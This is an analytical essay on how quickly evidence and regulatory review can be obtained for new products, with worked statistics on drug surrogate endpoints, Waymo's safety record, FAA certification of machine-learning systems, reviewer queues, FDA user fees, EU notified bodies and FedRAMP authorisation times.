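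Surrogates can be badly wrong, however. In the late 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, since patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose results were published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. If the trial had measured only heartbeats, the drugs would have looked successful. Bone density has also been misleading. In a four-year trial published in 1990, fluoride raised the density of women's spines by about 35%, but the new bone was evidently no stronger, since the women taking it had more fractures outside the spine than those on a placebo.

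A surrogate can therefore be reliable for one kind of drug and misleading for another that affects the body differently. Checking this takes long trials of several drugs, with both the surrogate and the real outcome measured in each. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. She blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process more than the science. AI could analyse the combined data quickly, but the companies holding it have to agree to share it first. Some of the caution also seems justified, given what happened with fluoride.

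Simulated evidence would go further and replace some of the patients with a computer model. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, built at the universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps, but developers still had to test the software on people afterwards. Replacing the human trial is much harder, because the model has to predict effects that nobody has yet seen. Even in osteoporosis, where the rat test is excellent, about one phase III trial in six fails, and for most diseases the laboratory evidence is far worse. AI models may well do better than rats. Researchers can check a model's predictions against finished trials, as long as the model did not learn from their results. For a drug that works in a new way there are no such trials, so the first check on the model would have to be a trial in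 people, with the usual follow-up.

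## Proving that rare failures are rare: driving and flight

In a drug trial, researchers wait for outcomes that a fair number of patients will have. The most important outcome for a driverless car or an airliner is a fatal failure, which a good machine should almost never have. The only direct evidence that a machine fails this rarely is a long record of operation without a fatal failure.

A short calculation gives the length of the record. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When n is large enough for this chance to fall to 5%, a system that really failed at rate p would produce such a clean record only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

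n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Showing with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence it takes 4.6/p. A single failure along the way raises the 95% requirement from 3/p to 4.7/p, and a second raises it to 6.3/p.

### The miles that money can buy

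In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's driverless car project, which later became the robotaxi company Waymo, had 55 test cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

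That conclusion depended on the size of the fleet. Miles add up across cars, as infections add up across participants in a vaccine trial, so 3,000 cars would drive the required miles in five months. At an assumed $150,000 each, the extra 2,900 cars would cost $435 million. Waymo raised $5 billion of debt in autumn 2026, partly to buy cars (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). So a large company can afford to buy this evidence.

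Real taxis drive less than the cars in this example because they have to charge and wait for passengers. In March 2026, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. It had no more than the 4,000 cars it had by October, so each car averaged at least 1,000 miles a week, compared with 4,200 in the example. At 1,000 miles a week each, 3,000 cars would need 21 months.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. The chance is 22% for cars half as deadly and 74% for cars a tenth as deadly. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths if the cars were as deadly as human drivers. A fleet of 20,000 taxis, each covering 1,000 miles a week, would need more than eight years to drive that far.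 Injury rates can be tested in far fewer miles. Americans report 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers on that measure.

The required mileage also depends on what counts as a failure. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). If a death like this counts, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If only deaths that the driverless car caused count, the human benchmark also has to exclude deaths the driver didn't cause, but the 1.09 figure includes them.

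### What a bigger fleet cannot do

Test cars share the road with the public. If new cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, 275 million miles would kill about 30 people. The company or a regulator would presumably stop the fleet long before then, but the number of deaths would depend on how many cars were on the road while investigators worked out what was wrong.

This is a good reason to grow in stages, and the 3/p rule gives a rough idea of how large each stage can be. After n miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is 3/n per mile. Driving another n miles should therefore cause at most about three deaths, whatever n is. A company that accepts this worst case can double its total mileage at each stage. If it drives another 100n miles instead, the worst case rises to 300 deaths.

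Going from 1 million miles to 275 million takes about eight doublings. Waymo announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023 and reached 271 million at the end of June 2026, so each doubling took about five months on average. The latest took more than eight months, counting from the 127 million miles that *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (CleanTechnica, 2025) gives for September 2025. The doubling rule is arithmetic, not Waymo's stated policy, but it shows why stages take calendar time. More cars shorten the driving within a stage, but the next stage has to wait for the results.

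Miles driven on older software may also not reflect how safe the current car is. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that recent miles dominate the total anyway. Pooling seems reasonable for judging whether its cars have been safer than human drivers so far. The pooled record is weaker evidence about next month's release, which Waymo assesses separately in a formal safety review before deployment. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every eight weeks. At 4 million miles a week, each version would cover 32 million miles, which is plenty for studying injuries but only about an eighth of what is needed to assess the death rate.

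New hardware makes this worse. In August 2026 Waymo had about 300 Ojai robotaxis with its sixth-generation driving system in commercial service, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). If none of the older cars' miles counted, those 300 would need more than 17 years at 1,000 miles a week each. That assumption is too strict, since much of the experience presumably carries over, but it is hard to say how much. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses a similar problem that insurers face when a fleet moves into new conditions.

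The 3/p rule assumes independent trials, but cars that share software also share its faults, so a bad update could make thousands of them fail in the same way on the same day. Software fixes can also fail; Hawkins (2026) reports in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that some of Waymo's problems persisted after one.

### Waymo's expansion

Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. Growth then sped up, with weekly rides rising from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September 2026, bringing the total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands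 driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

Waymo probably spent most of the eleven years before the Phoenix opening on technical work, since for much of that time its cars still needed a person ready to take over. Technical limits still affect where the cars go. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it had not yet begun fully driverless testing on the city's freeways. Waymo calls that testing the final step before it offers freeway routes to riders.

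Waymo launched in San Francisco in 2022 but could not charge for driverless rides there until California's utilities commission gave it a permit in August 2023. Waiting for the permit delayed the business more than the driving, because the cars could collect miles in the meantime.

Waymo's own caution shows most clearly in Dallas and Houston, where it began taking riders from an interest list in February 2026 and let anyone hail a car in August. The cars were already carrying members of the public without a driver, so neither a permit nor basic technical readiness seems to explain the six-month wait. A shortage of cars might explain it, and buying more would shorten that kind of wait. Bloomberg estimated that Dallas had about 100 cars in September, while San Francisco had over 1,200 (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

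Waymo has published its crash record as its mileage has grown. Waymo (2023) covers the first million miles, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the academic papers that followed, and Waymo (2026) and later updates bring the comparison up to date.

| Published | Driverless miles | Crashes, compared with human drivers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 1 million | Two police-reportable collisions | Waymo |
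| 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer with any injury | *Where ADS Crashes Differ* |
| 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% fewer with suspected serious injuries | eWeek |
| March 2026 | 170 million | 92% fewer with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with any injury | Waymo |
| June 2026 | 220 million | 94% and 82% fewer | Waymo |
| September 2026 | 271 million | 95% and 82% fewer | Waymo |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles for one to be statistically significant. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles at the national rate, so by the 3/p rule, even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, while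 the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

Most of these figures come from the company, but outside evidence supports them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a road-safety institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After excluding trivial incidents that a person would not report to the police, it found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers, though the sample was small. Insurance data over 25.3 million miles also show a reduction, with 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

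Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so injuries could be down partly because there is often nobody inside to hurt. But crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down 82%, and airbags go off in an empty Waymo too.

More driving will not help outsiders judge safety if companies don't publish their mileage. IIHS points out that US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates. Requiring companies to report mileage would fix this and cost much less than adding another thousand cars.

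### Why flight needs a different kind of proof

No budget is large enough to prove by flight testing alone that catastrophic failures are as rare as aviation authorities require. They conventionally want a catastrophic failure, one likely to destroy the aircraft, to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this takes about 3 billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would need over 340 years. To finish in five years, a manufacturer would have to keep nearly 70,000 aircraft in the air at all times, far more airliners than exist.

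Manufacturers partly get around this by testing components separately. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and needs only one of them. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Showing that one pump is reliable enough takes 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 pumps on test benches can complete in about four months. This doesn't work for software, because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment.

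Authorities therefore certify how a company develops software as well as the finished product. Before authorities grant a type certificate, which approves an aircraft design, engineers have to show their reasoning at each step. They start from what the aircraft must do, derive what each system and then each component must do, and only then write the code. Every part of the code should trace back to a requirement, and the functions whose failure would be most dangerous get the strictest checks. This process makes an unnoticed mistake less likely, and the safety record of airliners suggests that it works well, but it doesn't prove a failure rate of one in a billion.

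This method works poorly for systems that learn from data. An engineer can explain why a line of ordinary code is there, but a neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers set during training, none of which individually corresponds to a requirement. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes the links between requirements and design as broken. The usual measures of testing also fail. Engineers check that their tests of ordinary software have run every part of the code, but a neural network uses nearly all its parts on every input, so one test can achieve full coverage and show almost nothing.

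The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for "learned" AI, which does not change after installation, but it wants new methods of showing compliance. Each updated version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often a developer can improve the product. The FAA gives lower priority to "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and expects it to remain a research topic for more than three years.

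For learned AI, the roadmap proposes starting where failure does little harm, such as small drones and minor aircraft functions. The FAA and each company agree on criteria for one project at a time. Experience from several projects then informs general guidance, and later guidance for more critical systems. The FAA thought methods for the most critical systems might be possible in three to five years (between mid-2027 and mid-2029) if industry and government did focused research.

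The first steps have been slow. The aerospace company Collins worked with the FAA for over a year on a component that calculates the best cruising altitude, according to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025). Collins deliberately chose a modest function to test the certification process. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) began work in 2019 and was aiming to publish its standard for machine learning in June 2026.

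More money could pay for more projects at once and more FAA specialists to handle them. It could not easily let the steps happen at the same time, because the guidance for critical systems depends on experience with less critical ones. The FAA chose this sequence and could shorten it by accepting less experience at each step, but that would increase the risk to passengers.

### Substitutes for miles and hours

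Simulation is the easiest substitute to speed up with money, since it runs on computers. It also lets developers concentrate on dangerous moments. Suppose a child runs out close in front of a car once every 10 million miles. Simulating 3,000 realistic variations without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such cases. Collecting the same evidence on the road would take 30 billion miles. Waymo simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

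But people caused those crashes, and software may fail in situations that human drivers find easy. A developer can simulate only situations that a person has thought of or a program has generated. The simulator must also be wrong less often than the software is claimed to fail. If it wrongly shows a safe outcome in one case out of 100, it can't establish a failure rate of one in 1,000. Checking the simulator takes real driving, although probably much less than a direct test would.

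Near misses and minor crashes happen much more often than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner, like the surrogate endpoints in drug trials. They share the drawback that their relation to fatal events may differ for a new kind of driver. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions. Estimating deaths from all injuries together would therefore require knowing which types of crash kill people. So far, minor injuries seem to have understated Waymo's advantage, which is larger for serious injuries. Aviation has long used such data, and the FAA's first priority for using AI in safety work is to search flight records for warning signs. But the search requires records from aircraft already in service, so it helps more with the second year of operation than with the first approval.

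Formal verification avoids waiting for events by proving mathematically that a program meets a precise requirement for every permitted input. AI could make these proofs much cheaper, but the requirement can be hard to write. If a network replaces an equation that is slow to compute, one of the uses the FAA wants to study, engineers can state exactly how far its answer may differ from the correct one. To verify a network that detects people on a runway, they would have to define in terms of pixels what a person looks like in rain, at dusk or half hidden by a truck. Nobody knows how to do that completely, so a proof would cover only part of what the network has to do.

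Research on such methods is also slow to reach the people who need it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates ways of verifying these systems. It covers work from September 2021 to September 2024 but came out in June 2026. The 21-month delay seems to be due more to a backlog than to any step that had to take that long.

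A more practical approach is to put a simple monitor around the network. If the network's output goes outside safe limits, the monitor hands control to a conventional backup, and engineers have to prove only that the monitor and the backup work. In its roadmap, the FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safety should not control the aircraft all the time. Often the reason will be that the backup is much less useful than the network. A robotaxi's backup can pull over and stop, which is fine on a quiet street but dangerous on a freeway. An aircraft's backup has to keep the plane flying until it can land.

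## Whether paying for more reviewers shortens review

Once a company has gathered its evidence, someone at a regulator or certifier has to read it. Part of the wait is time in a queue, which more staff can shorten. How much time they save depends mainly on how busy the existing reviewers are.

### Why a small shortage of reviewers causes long waits

Suppose one reviewer needs a month on average for each file, though some files take much longer than others, and new files arrive at random. If the reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the time, then in the simplest standard model a file waits on average

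wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) months

before the reviewer opens it. That is one month for a reviewer who is busy half the time, 4 months at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The wait grows so sharply because a reviewer can't store up quiet weeks. Spare time is lost when no file is waiting, and when several files arrive together, a reviewer who is nearly fully booked has very little spare time for clearing the backlog.

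Waits are shorter when many reviewers share one queue, but the pattern is the same. Say an office receives 38 files a year and each takes one reviewer six months. Twenty reviewers can finish 40 files a year, so they are busy 95% of the time. The standard formula for a shared queue gives these averages:

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Wait (months) | Wait plus review (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
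| 20 | 95% | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 21 | 90% | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| 22 | 86% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 24 | 79% | 0.2 | 6.2 |

The 21st reviewer saves every applicant almost three months, and the 22nd saves less than one month. The next two together save about half a month. Hiring beyond that saves almost no more time unless reviewers share the work on each file, because a file still takes one reviewer six months.

If AI helped companies file 10% more applications, the office would receive about 42 a year but could finish only 40, so the backlog would grow for as long as this continued. Amodei worries that AI will produce drugs faster than the approval process can handle them, which would create this kind of backlog. AI could also help the reviewers. Cutting the work on each file from 6 months to 5.7 would shorten the wait about as much as hiring a 21st reviewer.

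### The drug user fees of 1992

The best real-world test of paying for more reviewers began in 1992, when the US Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The law let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency accepted goals for review times. Congress renewed the law in 1997 and 2002. The fee for an application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in fiscal year 1993 to $573,500 in 2004. By 2002, fees covered 47% of the cost of processing drug applications.

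Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, studied 662 new drugs that companies submitted between October 1979 and September 2002 and the FDA later approved. They measured the time from application to approval, which includes time the company spends answering objections. They estimated how approval times changed from year to year, allowing for the type of drug, whether the FDA gave it priority and several other differences, and then calculated what the times would have been without the law.

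For a typical drug, the estimated approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. Approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year before the law, and at that rate they would have reached 20.4 months by 2002. Berndt and colleagues attribute the remaining 6.2 months of the 10-month fall, or 62%, to the law. In their abstract, they round this up to two-thirds and describe the fall from 24.2 to 20.4 months as 6%, but it is 16%, the figure they give in the body of the paper.

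The two-thirds estimate is much less certain than it looks because it assumes the old trend would have continued. Given the paper's margin of error, approval times could have been falling by anywhere from almost zero to about 3.3% a year before the law. If they had kept falling at 3.3%, they would have reached 17.4 months without the law, which would then account for only about three months of the drop. If they had barely been falling, the law would account for nearly all ten months. The fees and goals very probably helped, but two-thirds is the middle of a wide range.

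Most of the gain came early. By 1997 the estimated time had fallen to 14.9 months, compared with 22.3 without the law. Over the next five years it fell by only another 0.7 months, although the FDA's fee income grew more than fivefold between 1993 and 2002. Berndt and colleagues suggest that the agency made the easiest improvements first. The smaller later gains are also consistent with the queue table.

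Their model exaggerates the slowdown somewhat. It shows approval times jumping from 14.9 months to 17.6 in 1998 because of the form of its equation. The equation assumes that the law's effect grows by a constant percentage for every year since 1992, and when the 1997 renewal begins, it switches to a smaller percentage for all those years at once. The plain medians, which don't have this problem, fell from 23.8 months for drugs submitted in the years just before the law to 15.2 under the first version and 12.3 under the second. The second version therefore brought about a third as much improvement as the first. Even this may slightly overstate the improvement, since the data leave out applications from 2002 that were still undecided in May 2004.

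Apart from diminishing returns, vacancies in the FDA commissioner's post could also explain the slowdown. The agency had no confirmed commissioner for two periods of more than 20 months each between 1997 and 2002. Some of Berndt and colleagues' calculations link such vacancies to slower approvals, but the results change a lot with the method. People at the agency and in industry also doubted that a vacancy affects everyday reviews.

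### Money, staff or deadlines

The 1992 law brought in fees, extra staff and review goals together, so it is hard to tell which of them worked. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) attributes faster approvals to the growing number of FDA staff, whether fees or taxes paid for them. The agency's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007). If staff numbers are what matters, then more reviewers do make reviews faster, but Congress could have achieved much the same with ordinary funding instead of fees.

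Changing the order of the queue also made a large difference. Drugs with priority status took only 61% as long to approve as other drugs, after allowing for the other differences that Berndt and colleagues measured. That is a bigger proportional saving than they credit to ten years of user fees, and the FDA can give a file priority without hiring anyone. But moving one file forward makes others wait longer, so this can't speed up everything. (Priority drugs may also have had clearer benefits, which would make them easier to approve.)

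The evidence is less encouraging for medical devices, for which Congress introduced similar fees in 2002. The Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act* summarises a study of FDA review times from 1991 to 2012, covering 67,491 applications through the 510(k) route and 825 for premarket approval. The study found no significant effect of the fees and, if anything, a small increase in review times. Review times had been falling by 4.5% a year for 510(k) applications and 8% a year for premarket approval before the fees, but fell much more slowly afterwards.

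This comparison sets a higher bar for the device fees than Berndt and colleagues set for the drug fees, which they compared with a trend of 1.7% a year. A decline of 8% a year, continued from 1991 to 2012, would have cut premarket reviews to about a sixth of their original length, and it seems unlikely that the FDA could have achieved this with or without fees. The easy improvements may have come before the device law but after the drug law. Still, the study is good evidence against assuming that a fee speeds up review wherever a legislature introduces one. It would be more informative about reviewers if the summary showed how many the fees paid for.

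Even where extra reviewers speed up reviews, they don't shorten other delays. Under the first version of the drug law, the FDA's goal was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, and it generally met its goals. But "acting" could mean sending the company a list of deficiencies. Only 14% of the standard drugs in Berndt and colleagues' data were approved within 12 months, and the slowest tenth of all drugs took more than 42 months. Berndt and colleagues also found that the law had no appreciable effect on the time spent in clinical development before filing, which is several times longer than the review.

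### What the deadlines did

The review goals worked as deadlines. The FDA had six months to review priority drugs and 12 months to review standard drugs, which the 1997 renewal gradually reduced to 10. If it missed the goals, Congress was not supposed to renew the fees. But an application that missed its 12-month deadline counted as one failure, whether the review took 13 months or 30, so reviewers had much less reason to hurry after a deadline than before it.

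Carpenter and colleagues tested whether this changed the timing of approvals. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review. For example, suppose 100 drugs are still under review at the start of month 12, and the FDA approves 20 of them that month and 4 of the remaining 80 in month 13. The monthly chance falls from 20% to 5% just as the deadline passes. Carpenter and colleagues compared the monthly chances before and after the law, allowing for differences between companies and diseases, and found that approvals had begun to bunch up just before the deadline. The FDA's first substantive responses on the riskiest devices also bunch up just before their 90-day goal.

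They then tracked safety withdrawals, changes to warning labels and similar events after the drugs were approved. Drugs approved just before the deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved very early or after the deadline. The obvious explanation is that reviewers hurried and missed things.

There are good reasons to doubt that haste explains all of the difference, though. Nobody assigned drugs to approval dates at random. Drugs approved very early were probably the easy cases, which would help explain why they did better. For many drugs approved after the deadline, the company had presumably received a list of deficiencies at the deadline and then had to fix them or supply more data. The better record of these drugs could come from that extra round of evidence, even if nobody hurried the other reviews.

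Carpenter and colleagues partly answer this by matching each drug with similar ones, and by comparing approvals just before the deadline with those just after it. The second method assumes that drugs approved in month 12 are about as difficult to review as those approved in month 13. However, the two groups can differ sharply, because reviewers choose which applications to finish before the deadline. Matching helps only with recorded differences, which don't include a reviewer's private doubts. A stronger test would use the change in the deadline itself. If haste is the cause, drugs approved in month 10 should have done worse after the deadline moved from 12 months to 10 than they did before.

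Withdrawal rates across all drugs don't settle whether faster approval made drugs less safe. Berndt and colleagues report that GAO counted 6 safety withdrawals among 193 drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 (3.1%) and 9 among 259 approved from 1993 to 2000 (3.5%). The FDA's own count, which included more products, gave 2.5% and 2.6%. Faster approval did not cause an obvious increase in dangerous drugs, but with so few withdrawals, even a doubling of the risk could have gone unnoticed. The bunching also involved a minority of drugs, since at most one standard drug in seven was approved before the 12-month deadline under the first version of the law.

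Extra reviewers shorten the wait before anyone reads the file, but a deadline may not be a substitute for them. If there are too few reviewers to meet a deadline, they must either read less carefully or send the company more questions, and only reading less carefully gets a product to patients sooner.

### When applicants pay the reviewer directly

In the European Union, manufacturers of most higher-risk medical devices pay their reviewer directly. The reviewer is a notified body, a private or public organisation that EU countries designate to certify products. An overloaded notified body can use these fees to hire staff without waiting for a legislature to approve its budget. If lack of funds were the main cause of slow review, certification should be quick.

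Notified bodies are slow to certify medical devices. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports regular surveys of these bodies for the European Commission. It measures the time from when the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract to when the certificate is issued. The table shows how long the bodies say they take to certify both a product and the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing and making devices.

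| Data up to | 6–12 months | 13–18 months | 19–24 months | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0% | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| October 2025 | 11% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| February 2026 | 8% | 51% | 31% | 10% |

These are percentages of notified bodies (36 to 39 answered each time), not certificates, so a small body counts as much as a large one. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that Team-NB, the bodies' trade association, also found that reviews typically take 13 to 18 months. Reaching a signed contract adds up to two months for about 65% of applications, but more than six months for around one in twenty.

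The process also doesn't seem to be getting faster. In 2023, 45% of notified bodies said they could certify only a quality system within 6 to 12 months, according to *Notified Body Survey on Certificates and Applications under the Medical Devices/IVD Regulation*. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 30%. Thirteen more bodies had joined by then, so the two figures cover different groups, and the newcomers may be slower.

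Even these durations may be too short, because they cover only certificates that notified bodies have already issued. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) gives totals for its 41 members, which hold about four fifths of the market. By the end of 2025 they had received 25,978 applications under the current regulation and issued 13,953 certificates, a difference of 12,025. They issued 4,270 certificates during 2025, or about 356 a month. At that pace, clearing the difference would take 34 months, which is also the average time a file would spend in a steady queue of that size. This estimate is rough, because manufacturers withdraw some applications and one application can lead to several certificates, but it suggests that many of the undecided files will take well over 18 months.

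A shortage of reviewers doesn't seem to be the main problem. In December 2025, 48 of 52 notified bodies were accepting new clients, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, though they may still have been making those clients wait. Total staff stayed at about 6,200 full-time equivalents in the second half of 2025. Lack of resources accounted for only about 6% of the reasons bodies gave in February 2026 for refusing applications. The most common reasons were that the product was outside the body's remit or that the application was incomplete.

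Manufacturers cause a large part of the delay. The Austrian National Public Health Institute reports that 46 notified bodies, surveyed in June 2025, estimated that manufacturers spent on average 56% of the time between contract and certificate revising their documents, and notified bodies spent the other 44% checking them. In the February 2025 survey, the manufacturers' share was 58%, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. The February 2026 survey did not update these shares, but only 14 of the 52 bodies in it said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. In December 2025, 48 of 52 said that manufacturers asked to postpone sending their technical documents, and nearly all of those said this disrupted their schedules. A postponement can waste hours that a reviewer had set aside, which makes the queue longer for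 everyone else.

The 56% figure comes from the notified bodies, which have an obvious interest in blaming their customers. Their estimates of their own share ranged from 20% to 90%. Only 17 of 53 had a system that could supply data on certification times, so most of the others were probably guessing.

If this split is accurate, about 9 months of a 16-month certification are spent with the manufacturer and 7 with the notified body. Doubling the notified body's speed would cut the total to 12.5 months. Even if the notified body answered instantly, the manufacturer would still need 9 months, so unlimited spending on reviewers would make certification at most 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the manufacturer's speed instead would cut the total to 11.5 months. Cheap AI labour should help most with the manufacturer's paperwork, and the manufacturer can buy that help without anyone's permission.

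The split may be different for a new AI product. Many current applicants already sell their devices under older EU rules and are moving them to the new regulation, so they have less reason to hurry. A start-up that cannot sell anything until it has its certificate would presumably answer questions faster. It would then spend a larger share of its waiting time on the notified body, and extra reviewers would help it more than they would help the average applicant in the survey.

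## Review times after changes of procedure

An agency can hire more reviewers to get more files through the same review. It can also change the review itself by dropping a step, asking for less, or accepting a conclusion it reached before. If such a change removes a delay, the delay was avoidable, unlike the wait for a nodule to grow. But a shorter review may also be less careful, and most reports of shorter reviews come from the agencies that shortened them.

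### Cloud services for US agencies

Most AI assistants run on their developers' computers and reach users over the internet, which makes them cloud services. Before a US agency uses one, the service normally needs a security authorisation through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration (GSA). On the older route, a company finds an agency to sponsor it, documents its security and pays an independent assessor to check it. The sponsoring agency authorises the service for its own use, and FedRAMP then does a final review so that other agencies can rely on the same documents.

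In summer 2025, GSA announced that authorisations now took about five weeks, down from an average of more than a year when the reform began in mid-2024. It credited FedRAMP 20x, a new route that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. That credit seems mostly misplaced, because the "under five weeks" that FedRAMP (2025) reported in July was the typical time for its own review of services that agencies had already authorised on the old route. By then FedRAMP had authorised 118 services in the fiscal year, only four of them through 20x.

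The five weeks therefore exclude the search for a sponsor, the documentation, the independent assessment and the agency's own decision. In its account of the year to September 2025, FedRAMP (2025) says the whole old process took two to three years for a company that found a sponsor. Suppose it took 30 months, including 12 for the final review. Cutting the final review to one month would make that step twelve times as fast, but the whole process would still take 19 months, which is about 1.6 times as fast as before.

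The old final review was long because of a queue. In autumn 2024 nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 in the coming year. Dividing 90 by 50, as for the notified bodies' backlog, gives an average review time of 1.8 years. That agrees with FedRAMP's statement that final reviews took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. By July 2025 fewer than 15 services were waiting, and FedRAMP had authorised over 100 in six months. At that pace the same calculation gives about four weeks, so most of the earlier 1.8 years must have been spent in the queue.

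FedRAMP cleared its queue without extra money. It completed 144 authorisations in one fiscal year, after averaging fewer than 50 a year over the previous five, as its *Timeline* records. During that year its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million and it lost about 50 people, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). It was down to 20 staff in July and had 28 in September.

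FedRAMP made two changes at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each one helped. In December 2024 it moved nearly all its staff to the backlog and put most other work aside. The number of people reviewing files may have risen even as total staff fell, so the case is poor evidence that the number of reviewers doesn't matter. FedRAMP also narrowed the final review. Reviewers now checked that agencies had the information to judge the risk for themselves, rather than trying to eliminate all risk.

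FedRAMP therefore deliberately reduced its own scrutiny. It is much less clear that the services became less secure, because the slow review had not protected them very well either. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, report that Microsoft failed for years to explain fully how a product for sensitive government data protected information moving between its servers. In late 2024 reviewers reported a "lack of confidence" in their ability to assess the product's security, but FedRAMP still authorised it. Dudley and Burke also point out that companies hire and pay their own independent assessors. A useful test would compare security breaches in services authorised before and after the change, but breaches are rare and agencies may not notice them for years.

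### How the 2026 rules have performed

Under FedRAMP 20x, companies show measurable results, called Key Security Indicators, that software can check repeatedly. Companies can also apply without an agency sponsor, which could save more time than any change to the final review, since some agencies never sponsor anyone.

The new route soon had too few reviewers. FedRAMP received 26 complete applications for its first pilot between May and August 2025 and had finished reviewing only 13 by the end of September, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said that it did not have the staff and that too many applications were "not good enough" and took a lot of time, MeriTalk reported. A six-week government shutdown then interrupted the remaining reviews.

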